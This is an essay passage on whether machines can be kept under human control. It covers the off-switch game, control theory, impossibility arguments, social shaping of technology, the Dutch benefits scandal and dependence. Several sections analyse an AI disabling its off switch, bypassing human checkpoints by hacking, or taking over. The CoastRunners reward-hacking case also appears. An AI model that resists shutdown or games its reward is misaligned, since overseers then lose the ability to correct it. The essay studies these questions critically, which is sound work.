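In a 1951 radio talk, Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, asks whether a machine would have any reason to let people switch it off. It comes closest to a formal answer to Wiener.

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an act but doesn't know whether it would be good or bad for the human. It can act at once without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait while she decides whether to allow it or press the off switch. Its goal is to maximise her utility, whatever that turns out to be.

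Suppose the act is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. These numbers are an illustration and do not come from the paper. Switching off is worth 0, and the other options are worth

acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

waiting for a faultless human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is worth 4 more than the best alternative because the human lets the good act through and stops the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse when the human is rational, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks both outcomes are possible. The robot learns about what she wants from her decision.

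People make mistakes, however. If she errs at rate e, she allows a good act with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. A robot that always acted would be right 60% of the time, so it gains from asking her only if she is right more often than that. The same calculation for a more confident robot shows how quickly the incentive to ask shrinks.

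| Probability that the act is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a faultless human | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The bottom row shows the conventional machine with a fixed objective. If the machine is certain that the act is good, any chance of human error makes waiting the worse option.

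The human in the paper errs less often when more is at stake. She allows an act worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. If β is 5, she makes the wrong choice about 12% of the time when 10 units are at stake, and 45% of the time when only 1 is. For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

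Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how strongly her decision responds to the value of the act, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what her knowledge contributes, and the second is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random. Deferring to her is therefore worthwhile when the robot is uncertain and her choices track her interests. The paper's counterexample is a driverless car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

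Designers cannot avoid this problem by making the robot doubt everything. In the paper's simulations, a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. More uncertainty than that strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

Wiener told people to be quite sure of the purpose they put into a machine. The off-switch game describes a machine that is safer because its designers leave it uncertain about its goal. The game also makes precise his idea that feedback should go through people, since a person who presses the switch both stops the machine and gives it information about its goal.

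### What the game assumes

Unlike Wiener's overseers, the human in the game has time to decide, and waiting for her decision doesn't reduce the payoff. If waiting did reduce the payoff by c, its value would fall to 6 − 10e − c. With a human who errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5 − c, so acting at once is better if c is more than 3. This becomes more likely as the work gets faster. The game also consists of a single decision, so it cannot represent a machine that cooperates only until it is strong enough to stop cooperating.

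She also knows what the act is worth to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption. In its example, a human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the machine knows which system the deletion code fits. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. New code is worth 5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes. All four combinations are equally likely.

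If the machine always asks, her best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of 1. If it runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the average rises to 1.75. The best joint policy therefore has the machine bypass her half the time, even though she never makes a mistake and the machine wants only what she wants. Garber and colleagues also prove that a machine that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer, so the game gives little reason to expect Good's ultraintelligent machine to do so. Simple fixes, such as giving the human more information or the machine less, sometimes make the machine defer less.

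The game also has a single human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that their two players could represent humanity and all AI systems, but a population has no single utility function until someone decides how to combine its members' interests. In the rented building, the human in the game would presumably be the landlord, and the machine would defer to him. Russell's book discusses conflicts between people, but the paper leaves the case of a second human to future work.

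Perhaps the largest assumption in the off-switch game is that the robot already aims to maximize the human's utility and treats her choices as evidence about it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. The game is good evidence that an intelligent machine need not resist correction, but neither paper shows how to train a real system to have the goal the game assumes.

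### Control theory for the whole system

In *Out of Control* (2025), Elija Perrier proposes returning to control theory, the mathematics that Wiener's warning came from. Engineers use it to keep aircraft and power stations stable, and to prove how far a system can stray under stated conditions. AI safety research relies mostly on experiments with particular models, whose results are hard to generalise or compare. Perrier wants to put control theory at the centre of alignment research, along with an agreed ten-layer list of the places where someone can measure an AI system and act on it.

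| Layer | Example of a control |
|---|---|
| 1. Physical infrastructure | Adjust a chip's voltage and clock speed |
| 2. System software | Restrict which files and connections a program can reach |
| 3. AI framework | Cap the size of each training update |
| 4. Model architecture | Remove connections that contribute little |
| 5. Training process | Select the data and design the objective |
| 6. Behavioural output | Filter answers, or pass doubtful cases to a person |
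| 7. Interpretability and explanation | Alter internal parts linked to an unwanted behaviour |
| 8. Preference and reward | Train on people's judgements of the model's answers |
| 9. Multi-agent and social | Set rules and incentives for groups of agents |
| 10. Societal impact | Pass laws, require audits, hold public debate |

Controls at one layer can strengthen or weaken controls at another. For example, a badly designed training data pipeline can undermine a sophisticated output filter.

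Perrier illustrates the proposal with a toy model that joins layers 5 and 6. Let w be the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and let y be a score for its behaviour, such as a measure of toxicity. Then

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t)

y(t) = c·w(t) + v(t),

where u is the correction the engineer chooses, c states how much each weight contributes to the score, and ξ and v are random noise. The aim is to keep y near a target without large weights or violent corrections. Standard theory divides the work in two. A procedure called a Kalman filter estimates the weights from the scores, and a controller then makes a correction in proportion to the estimate.

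A case with only one weight, which the paper doesn't work out, shows how this helps. Suppose the engineer observes the weight directly and wants to hold it at zero. If deviations and corrections are penalized equally, the best rule removes about 62% of the deviation at each step. If corrections are penalized ten times as heavily, it removes about 27%. In the earlier example of the late overseer, the fraction he removed was a guess, but an engineer can calculate it with control theory.

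The calculation is limited by its equations, which leave out most of what makes AI hard to control. They treat the score as a weighted sum with known weightings, whereas a large model's behaviour depends on billions of weights in ways that nobody can write down. Even in the toy model, the filter can miss changes once there is a second weight. If both weights contribute equally to the score, and noise raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1, the score stays the same. Engineers can read their own model's weights directly, but they can't reliably predict what those weights will make it do in a new situation.

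An autopilot's guarantees hold for a mathematical model of the aircraft, and they are useful because engineers have checked that model against real flights. Nobody has a comparably tested model of an AI agent, and Perrier lists "tractable but faithful" models of such agents as future work. To critics who call AI systems too complex for this approach, Perrier replies that control theory has methods for uncertain systems and can provide useful bounds from approximate models. This is fair, but such a bound protects people only if someone has measured how far the real system departs from the model. So far, Perrier has offered a research programme and a helpful overview. The theory also assumes that someone has already chosen the target for y, as a person sets a thermostat.

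### Whether full control is possible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that no amount of theory will be enough. He asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He accepts that a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable, but he considers only the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

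Yampolskiy's best illustration is a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would do him good. Literal obedience is dangerous, but a car that makes every decision itself leaves the passenger with no control. The intermediate kinds of control trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither. He concludes that humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both".

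His formal proof concerns literal obedience. Someone gives the machine the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has failed to carry out the order. The proof is correct but shows very little, because a human employee could not carry out the order either, and a machine that failed at this one command might still stop whenever someone asked it to.

The car example is stronger, but it assumes that control means giving orders. Chin and colleagues ask whether people care more about achieving their goals. By that standard, a passenger who wanted a toilet and arrives at one has lost nothing.

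Yampolskiy also collects impossibility results from other fields. One, from cybernetics, is that a regulator that works by correcting errors can never be perfect. The better it works, the smaller the error it has to work from, and a perfect one would eliminate the information it needs. Similarly, in the thermostat equation, no finite amount of power would bring the output exactly to the setting. Thermostats still work, though, and a proof that perfect control is impossible leaves open how good imperfect control can be.

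Yampolskiy's argument also needs the premise that imperfect control is not enough. He holds that safety cannot be partial where human survival is at stake. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out a later version of his argument, taken from an interview, as numbered premises. In that version, a guarantee of permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more. Nobody has achieved that with any complex program, and existential risks allow no second chance. He compares such a guarantee to a perpetual motion machine.

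This argument is hard to reject if a single failure of any kind would end human life, but if most failures are small and people can recover from them, it proves only that control will need constant maintenance, as aviation does. Yampolskiy's 2020 paper allows for this second possibility. It says that a system could be very beneficial with only limited risk if people gave up some of its capability for more control. The paper also concedes a point to Wiener's critics by noting that people in control of a machine may give it malevolent orders.

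### Elkus and the unbeatable adversary

Yampolskiy's worst case resembles the imaginary opponent that Elkus objected to a year earlier. Elkus compares the followers of Wiener, Turing and Good to horror writers, who must follow two conventions. The first is that the monster is unknowable to its victims but can predict everything they do. The second is that it adapts without limit, while every safeguard is finite and so must have a loophole. Together these conventions make the monster unstoppable, and Elkus finds it rather disappointing when the proposed answer is to spend a lot of money on mathematics.

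He has identified a real fault in some arguments. If people answer every proposed safeguard by saying that a cleverer machine would get round it, no evidence could count in a safeguard's favour. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) discusses a premise of this kind, that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw giving access to critical functions, and that a superintelligent agent will find it. The flaw plausibly exists, but whether a particular machine can find and use it before anyone notices depends on its computing power, its access and the time available. Makers of safes state how long a burglar would need to open one, and the owner makes sure that a guard will arrive sooner. Researchers working on "AI control" take a similar view. They assume that a model may work against its overseers and ask how the overseers can stay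 safe anyway.

Wiener's framing doesn't require an adversary. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who point out that people have one key advantage over a more intelligent machine because they design it and choose its goals. The off-switch game takes this approach. The human and robot aren't in a contest, and the problem is to find which goals would make deference worthwhile for the robot. If a machine would be unstoppable, the people who decide what to build can still solve the problem by not building it.

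### Pinker and the wish to dominate

In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that fear of AI confuses intelligence with motivation: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Human reasoning comes with a desire to dominate rivals and amass resources because natural selection, a competitive process, produced it. A designed machine has no such history, and Pinker sees no reason why it should want to enslave anyone.

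This is a good answer to anyone who infers a will to power from intelligence alone, as Wiener comes close to doing in his analogy with slaves, but it doesn't answer the argument about off switches. If a machine is certain it should fetch the coffee, an errand worth 10, and a human presses the switch by mistake one time in twenty, then leaving the switch alone is worth 9.5 on average and disabling it is worth 10. The machine needs no instinct for survival or interest in rivals to prefer disabling the switch, because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument does need a machine that pursues a goal, foresees that someone may interrupt it, and can act to prevent that, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary coffee maker.

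Pinker calls the fear of a badly specified goal self-refuting. He argues that people who hold it must assume that engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and that a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains would be too stupid to understand what people meant. He considers the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions and balance conflicting goals part of intelligence itself.

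The point about the machine conflicts with his own distinction between being smart and wanting something. If the two differ, a machine can understand perfectly what its makers meant and still pursue what they specified. A lawyer who exploits a loophole may know exactly what the contract's drafters intended. The engineers only have to miss a difference between the conditions in which they tested a machine and those in which people use it, which competent engineers can do.

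Pinker is more persuasive about institutions. Engineers develop technology step by step, testing and adjusting it as they go. Governments learned from accident statistics, and he reports that deaths in industry, transport and the home have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He adds that a machine with ambitions would be helpless unless people built its processors and connected it to the world, and his answer to the threat of a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer is not to build one.

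*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses a related argument, that people will have checkpoints at which they can intervene. Some would come after a superintelligence exists, such as the decision to give it access to weapons, or its dependence on people for resources. A machine could bypass these by hacking. Earlier checkpoints, when people decide what to build and what to connect it to, do not have this weakness, but they work only if people can recognise a dangerous machine in advance and every capable developer then holds back. Pinker does not explain how either would happen. His confidence also rested partly on his description of the AI of 2019 as incapable of stepwise or abstract reasoning, which is now out of date.

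Accident statistics made cars and factories safer because accidents were common and society survived them. Safety engineers could not learn this way from a failure that could happen only once, just as Wiener's war machine could not learn from real nuclear wars. Pinker's method is right for the far more numerous failures that people survive. It works through feedback, so someone has to find out about the harm in time and be able to act on it.

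## The case for asking who shapes the technology instead

The people harmed by a technology are often the first to notice the harm, but they seldom have the power to change the technology. Writers who would replace Wiener's framing start from this problem. They can accept that machines sometimes escape control, but they think a field devoted to controlling machines will overlook most of the harm.

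### Planners, bicycles and the word "shaping"

Writing about city planning in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Rittel and Webber called problems of social policy "wicked" and contrasted them with "tame" ones like a chess puzzle, where the solver knows when he has finished. Street crime has no such end point. One person blames too few police, another too many guns, a third too little opportunity, and each explanation implies a different remedy. Planners also can't experiment freely, because a motorway built as a trial can't easily be removed. Wiener thought a machine could learn only a game with a clear test of success, but people facing a wicked problem disagree about what success is.

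Sociologists reached a similar view by studying machines. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, used the bicycle as an example. Lawson's Bicyclette failed commercially, though it appears in simplified histories as a milestone on a direct line from the high-wheeled penny-farthing to the modern bicycle. In the 1880s, manufacturers were selling some of the designs that appear in those histories only as curiosities.

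Pinch and Bijker explain which designs survived by asking which groups cared about the bicycle and what it meant to each. On their account, something is a problem only if it is a problem for some group. Women were one group. Custom kept them off the high-wheeler, and in 1885 an advice column told a young lady that riding was "not in itself sinful" and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Another group was people who hated bicycles and threw stones at riders.

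An argument over a design can end without anyone solving the original problem. *The Social Construction*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the air-filled tyre as an example. Dunlop saw it as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it, because it was ugly and awkward to engineer. Sport cyclists weren't bothered by vibration, but they accepted the tyre because it made them faster.

Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman gave the approach its name in a 1985 collection, *The Social Shaping of Technology*. They complained that social scientists studied the effects of technology but neglected an earlier question: "What has shaped the technology that is having 'effects'?" (quoted in Pittinsky, 2019, *The Social Shaping of Technology (SST)*). *Introductory essay*, written for the second edition (MacKenzie and Wajcman, 1999), argues that this question matters politically because people who believe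 technology follows its own logic will ask how to adapt to it, and the public will stop debating which direction it should take. MacKenzie and Wajcman preferred "shaping" to "construction" because they didn't want readers to think they doubted the physical reality of machines, and their examples include bridges that fell down regardless of what their builders believed.

### Who is the designer?

Wiener warned that a machine might carry out its designer's stated purpose too literally. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* asks who this designer is and whether his intentions were innocent to begin with.

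Thomas Edison's light bulb shows how prices can shape a technical decision. MacKenzie and Wajcman, drawing on the historian Thomas Hughes, explain that Edison had to sell electric light for no more than the price of gas light, and that copper wire was one of his main costs. When the same current I flows through a lamp of resistance R and wires of resistance r, the wires waste I²r while the lamp uses I²R, so the ratio of waste to use is r/R. To take illustrative numbers, if Edison accepted a ratio of one tenth, a 1-ohm lamp would need wires of 0.1 ohm, but a 100-ohm lamp could use wires of 10 ohms. Over the same distance, wire with a hundred times the resistance contains a hundredth of the copper. Edison therefore looked for a filament with high resistance. An engineer who saw only the finished bulb might not guess that the price of gas had influenced its design.

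The designers of early suspension bridges also had private reasons for their choices. James Finley, an American who sold licences to his patent, chose proportions that made the sums easy for craftsmen with little mathematics. Claude-Louis Navier, a French state engineer who hoped for promotion as a mathematical scientist, designed a bridge to show what deductive mathematics could do. Each man's circumstances shaped his design, though neither was a villain.

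This argument also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. In almost every case MacKenzie and Wajcman know of, no single force dominated. Personal computing came out of microchips, hobbyists who wanted a machine to play with, radicals who wanted to free computers from armies and corporations, and earlier work on shared mainframes. IBM, the most powerful company in the business, arrived late and eventually lost much of its dominance. So many people and groups shaped the personal computer that it is hard to tell which of them should answer for the result.

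Early choices can still matter more than later ones. The economist Brian Arthur pointed out that many technologies improve as people adopt them. Suppose program A starts with a quality of 10 and gains 1 point with each customer, while program B starts at 12 and gains 2. If the first three customers happen to choose A, it reaches 13 while B is still at 12, and every later customer who compares the two will also choose A. With the same three customers, B would have reached 18. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that a demonstrably better rival will probably overcome such a lead, because its makers can sell at a loss until it catches up. MacKenzie and Wajcman accept much of this but think the merits of rival technologies are usually uncertain, in which case building on what already exists is the low-risk choice. On that view, an objection is more useful before the first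 customers sign up than afterwards.

### The purpose "we" desire

Wiener told his readers to be sure of the purpose "we really desire", but people have often wanted opposite things from the same machine. In 1784, a French observer praised the brocade loom because it employed twice as many workers as a plain one, while English manufacturers were committed to saving labour. An engineer told to build the best loom would have needed to know whose purpose it was meant to serve.

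A group may lack a common purpose even if each member knows exactly what he wants. The French mathematician Condorcet described the difficulty in the eighteenth century. Suppose three tenants have to tell a heating system what to aim for:

| Tenant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground floor | Low bills | Warmth | Clean air |
| First floor | Warmth | Clean air | Low bills |
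| Top floor | Clean air | Low bills | Warmth |

Two of the three prefer low bills to warmth, two prefer warmth to clean air, and two prefer clean air to low bills. Whichever goal the engineer chooses, a majority would rather have another. Many votes do produce a clear winner, but the example shows that "what we want" may have no answer until someone picks a rule for combining wishes, and different rules favour different people.

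*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) brings this problem into AI research. It begins with Wiener's sentence and takes the technical work on it seriously, but observes that most of that work assumes one person directing one machine. The paper calls for "social value alignment", in which AI systems follow principles that the people affected by them widely endorse. A machine might follow its operator's instructions, intentions or preferences, but any of these could be misinformed, irrational or unethical. Gabriel and Ghazavi also argue that technology can't be neutral between values, because any widely used technology makes some outcomes easier to reach and others harder.

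Gabriel and Ghazavi don't think counting opinions would be enough. In the Moral Machine experiment, researchers asked millions of people how self-driving cars should choose between lives. Most respondents favoured saving more lives over fewer, but the answers were noisy and varied between cultures, and people in poorer countries tended to give more weight to lives of higher status. Gabriel and Ghazavi consider that last preference hard to justify however many people share it. They favour inclusive discussion instead, partly because those affected have a right to be heard and partly because each person sees only some of the truth. They don't explain who would convene this discussion or what should happen if it ended in disagreement, although researchers have since tried some methods of public input.

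### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a strong reason to think that machines can do harm even when they obey, so we can't put off asking whose purpose they serve.

The Netherlands pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and settles the account later. From 2013, the tax office that ran this scheme used a risk model to choose which applications to examine. The model was trained on past applications and scored new ones for the likelihood of error or fraud. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that officials had to check the highest-scoring applications by hand but received no explanation of the scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory.

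Most of the damage came after the flag. The tax office treated small faults, such as missing paperwork or a shortfall in the parent's own contribution, as grounds for reclaiming the entire benefit. To illustrate, a parent who had received €10,000 a year for three years and paid €200 too little herself might owe €30,000. If officials decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, they also refused her a normal repayment plan. The usual estimate in 2021 was that about 26,000 parents had been victims, but the compensation scheme has since recognised more than 30,000.

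Parents had a legal right to object, but it did them little good. Many never learned what they had supposedly done wrong, and some who asked for their files received blacked-out pages. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax office, warned that it had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax office, and the government resigned the following month.

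A more obedient model would have helped only some of these parents. If it had done exactly what the tax office wanted, it would have flagged every application with a fault and no others. That would have spared parents who had made no mistake, but a mother with a missing document would still have owed everything.

An off switch would not have protected her either, because the off-switch game protects whoever holds the switch, and the parents didn't hold it. Suppose that stopping a benefit is worth 2 to the tax office and −10 to the family. If the robot from the game asks the tax office, it gets permission every time. The robot defers exactly as it should, yet each decision leaves the two parties 8 points worse off in total.

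Wiener's framing still explains part of what went wrong. An official who sees a score without the reasons for it lacks the information to intervene, as Wiener's overseers do. A clear explanation might have led some officials to drop a groundless suspicion. But the tax office did receive plenty of corrective information, in complaints, a report by the national ombudsman and Palmen's memo, and for years nobody with the authority to act on it did.

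The scandal is weaker evidence about AI than many accounts suggest. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agencies that arranged the childcare, which didn't require a risk score. The model made a harsh policy more selective and harder to question, but the policy could have ruined families without it.

### Who decides what counts as safety?

Rittel and Webber observed that how someone explains a problem largely determines the remedy they choose. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led the White House science office, applied this to AI in "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They argued that a mainly technical approach to safety was insufficient, and that no group of experts, certainly not technologists alone, should decide which risks count, which harms matter and whose values a safe system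 should follow. Who counts as an expert depends on the risk. If the risk is a model that ignores instructions, the experts are the people who train models, most of whom work for the companies that sell the models, but a welfare lawyer may know more about the risk of a wrongful accusation of fraud.

A narrow group can control the definition even when the subject is ethics. Gabriel and Ghazavi report that AI ethics guidelines from many organisations converge on values such as transparency, fairness and privacy. They also cite critics who found that such statements promote a "limited, technologically deterministic, expert-driven view". Agreement among the people who write guidelines is poor evidence that everyone else agrees.

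The philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung object to describing alignment as a problem that a large enough scientific effort could "solve". In "Against the Manhattan Project Framing of AI Alignment", they identify five assumptions behind this description: that alignment is all or nothing, that it is a single natural category, that it is mainly a technical matter, that people can realistically achieve it, and that people can define it clearly enough to know when they have. Friederich and Dung reject this picture and fear it encourages companies to develop and release AI faster than is responsible. A government that believes alignment can be solved may let a company proceed once the company announces a solution.

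Their criticism is compatible with much of the case for control. They take seriously the possibility that AI systems could take over human affairs, and someone who thinks alignment comes in degrees can still insist on an off switch that works. But their criticism is an objection to treating the problem of purpose as technical work to finish before turning to politics.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect it to transform society over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They argue that people can keep control by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring, limits on access and automatic cut-outs, without relying on a model to behave well. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so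 email filters and browsers are better places for defences. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about inequality and concentrated power than about losing control of AI, and warn that restricting AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power further. In a follow-up guide in September 2025, they explained that by "normal" they did not mean mundane or predictable.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that the remaining questions are mostly about institutions depends heavily on their forecast that control will be fairly tractable. If companies quickly give capable agents wide access to important systems, there will be less time to build the ordinary safeguards their argument relies on.

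In "A New Control Problem?", the philosopher Sven Nyholm asks whether more control over AI is always good. He notes that Bostrom and Russell write as though it were, yet people generally admire self-control and condemn complete control over another person. He argues that the more a robot resembles a human being, the more troubling the wish to dominate it becomes, at least symbolically. If people could regard an AI system as an extension of themselves, controlling it might count as self-control and even as a virtue. Wiener doubted that an intelligent slave would stay obedient, but Nyholm's objection would apply even to an obedient one. The objection has little bearing on a benefits model, which does not resemble a person, though what the tax office did to the parents is wrong by the same moral intuition.

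### Winner's criticism and the low bridges

Langdon Winner shares many of the political concerns of social shaping, but he also wrote one of the best-known attacks on its academic form. In "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty" (1993), he complained that scholars like Pinch and Bijker explain in detail how a technology came about but show little interest in how it then affects people. They study the groups that took part in the dispute over a technology and can easily miss those who were never heard. They also describe how the dispute ended without judging whether the outcome was good.

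MacKenzie and Wajcman concede the first two points. They accept that historians usually find the relevant groups by looking in documents, and that women, ethnic minorities and manual workers may be missing from them precisely because others shut them out. They also admit that their own first edition focused on how society influences machines and neglected how machines influence society. But *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* records the complaint that earlier work by Winner and others presupposed a view of technical change that the evidence does not support. Winner himself argued that people lose control of technology by coming to depend on it.

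In a 1980 essay, Winner made famous the story that Robert Moses built low parkway bridges to keep buses from the beaches, using it as proof that objects can have politics. Gabriel and Ghazavi repeat the story as fact, while Elkus calls it discredited. The evidence supports neither view. In 1999, the sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out that the authorities banned buses and commercial vehicles from such parkways anyway, and that other roads led to the beaches. But in 2017 the historian Thomas Campanella compared bridge heights and found that those on Moses's Southern State Parkway were lower than those on similar roads nearby. Moses may well have meant to keep buses out permanently, but nobody has proved it.

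Winner's criticism doesn't depend on Moses's motives. A tall bus couldn't pass under the bridges even if Moses only wanted to save money on concrete. And however bad his motives were, the bridges excluded hardly anyone if passengers could take another road to the beach. To find out whom the bridges harmed, a researcher would need the clearances, the bus routes and some record of who reached the beach.

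The same is true of AI. Knowing that a company built a model for profit, or that its engineers all came from similar backgrounds, gives an investigator good reasons to look for particular harms, but it doesn't establish that they occurred. A model from a public-spirited laboratory could also be more dangerous than a commercial one. Winner's objection doesn't undermine the Dutch case, because the evidence there is what happened to the parents. It is a bigger problem for any argument that condemns or excuses a system by describing the people who made it.

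Elkus suggests why a technology's origins explain less over time. Its makers' interests may have a large effect while people are still arguing over what it is for, but once the design has settled, its consequences are only loosely connected to those interests. If so, asking who shapes a technology is most useful early, which is also when Gabriel and Ghazavi want technologists to ask whether they should build it at all.

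### Fair instructions to a machine that doesn't follow them

Defenders of Wiener's framing can reply that a fair decision doesn't help if the machine ignores it, as with the thermostat that ignores its tenants' vote. A fair decision can also go wrong when the machine does respond to its instructions.

Gabriel and Ghazavi describe an AI agent that researchers trained in 2016 to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game, by rewarding it for its score. The agent collected more points by going in circles and crashing into things, and it never finished the race. Even if everyone with an interest in the boat had discussed the goal and voted unanimously that it should finish the race, an engineer who used the same score as the reward would have got the same behavior. Settling who chose the goal would not have prevented the failure, which came from translating the goal into a reward.

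The example also shows a limit of Pinch and Bijker's method. Bijker later wrote that machines work because the relevant social groups have accepted them, and MacKenzie and Wajcman think this gives too little weight to the material world. A group can accept a machine as safe and be wrong about it. If an agent behaves well in tests but badly in use, agreement among the people who approved it won't change what it does.

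Gabriel and Ghazavi call the ability to follow instructions and intentions a possible stepping stone towards social value alignment. Critics who want the public to direct AI therefore have their own reason to support technical work on control. But the tax office could already control its risk model. Its officials could have removed the nationality indicator or stopped using the scores whenever they chose, and the parents needed someone with the power to make them do it.

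## Losing control through dependence, without a rebellious machine

An owner may have a working off switch and the legal right to use it, but depend on the machine too much to turn it off. Suppose the landlord dismisses his caretaker once the learning thermostat runs the boiler, and later removes the manual valves because nobody uses them. One winter he and his tenants agree that the device keeps the flats too cold. They can switch it off, but then the building would have no heating. The machine isn't resisting them, and they don't disagree about its purpose. People who see dependence as the main danger think both sides of the framing dispute focus on the wrong problem.

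### Winner and reverse adaptation

Langdon Winner made this argument at length in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He asked what truth there could be in the old complaint that technology is out of control, given that machines have no wills. He pointed out that a large technical system works only if it has things such as trained staff, steady customers and helpful regulations. People who rely on the system have to provide these things, so they rearrange their surroundings to suit it.

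One result is what Winner called "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. An organisation that already has a tool looks for purposes that justify keeping it. It may promote the needs it serves, or try to influence the officials who regulate it. On a small scale, a landlord whose thermostat measures temperature but not damp may come to judge comfort by temperature alone.

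In *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, Elkus compares dependence on technology to an abusive relationship, in which the terms shift slowly against one partner, who also becomes less able to notice or leave. He concludes that better specification in advance and repairs afterwards may both fail. As a partial remedy, Winner suggested deliberately disconnecting some technologies for a while to find out what people had come to depend on.

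### Why each side delegates

Armed forces can drift into dependence through decisions that each look sensible. In Elkus's example, they buy information technology to become more flexible and decentralised, but generals give in to the temptation to command corporals by video link. The computer networks then become targets, and the fighting grows too complicated and fast for people to manage. Analysts tell their civilian superiors that the only way to fight back at "machine speed" is to delegate even more to machines. Elkus says the generals behave as if a hostile computer were manipulating them, although no such computer exists.

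A small game, which is not his, shows why neither side stops. Two rival states each decide whether people or machines will direct their air defences. The table shows one state's payoffs, and the other state faces the same choice.

| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people in charge | 3 | 1 |
| Delegate | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, delegating is worth 1 point more. Both therefore delegate and get 2 each, when they could have had 3.

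The states can avoid this outcome if they play the game repeatedly. Each can promise to keep people in charge unless the other delegates, and to delegate permanently if it does. A state that breaks the agreement gains 1 point in that round and loses 1 in every later round, so the agreement holds if each state values a round at least half as much as the one before it. But each must be able to see whether the other has delegated, and the satellites that count missile silos can't show whether a person or a program approves a launch.

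### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early twentieth century that thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

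This is a problem for anyone who wants the public to have a say before a design is settled, because the public and the engineers know least about what they are deciding at that stage. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose faults would show up quickly and cost little to correct. He didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem.

It can be worth paying more for a system that is cheap to replace. Suppose a landlord can buy one heating system for £10,000, but replacing it would cost £20,000 once the building has been altered to suit it. Another costs £11,000 to buy and only £2,000 to replace. If p is the chance that he will want to replace the system, the expected costs are 10,000 + 20,000p and 11,000 + 2,000p. The second system is the better buy whenever p is above about 6%, even if he doesn't know what might go wrong.

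Change can still happen late. Governments phased out leaded petrol after manufacturers had built generations of engines to run on it, but the last country to stop selling it for cars did so in 2021, almost a century after it first went on sale.

### Gradual disempowerment

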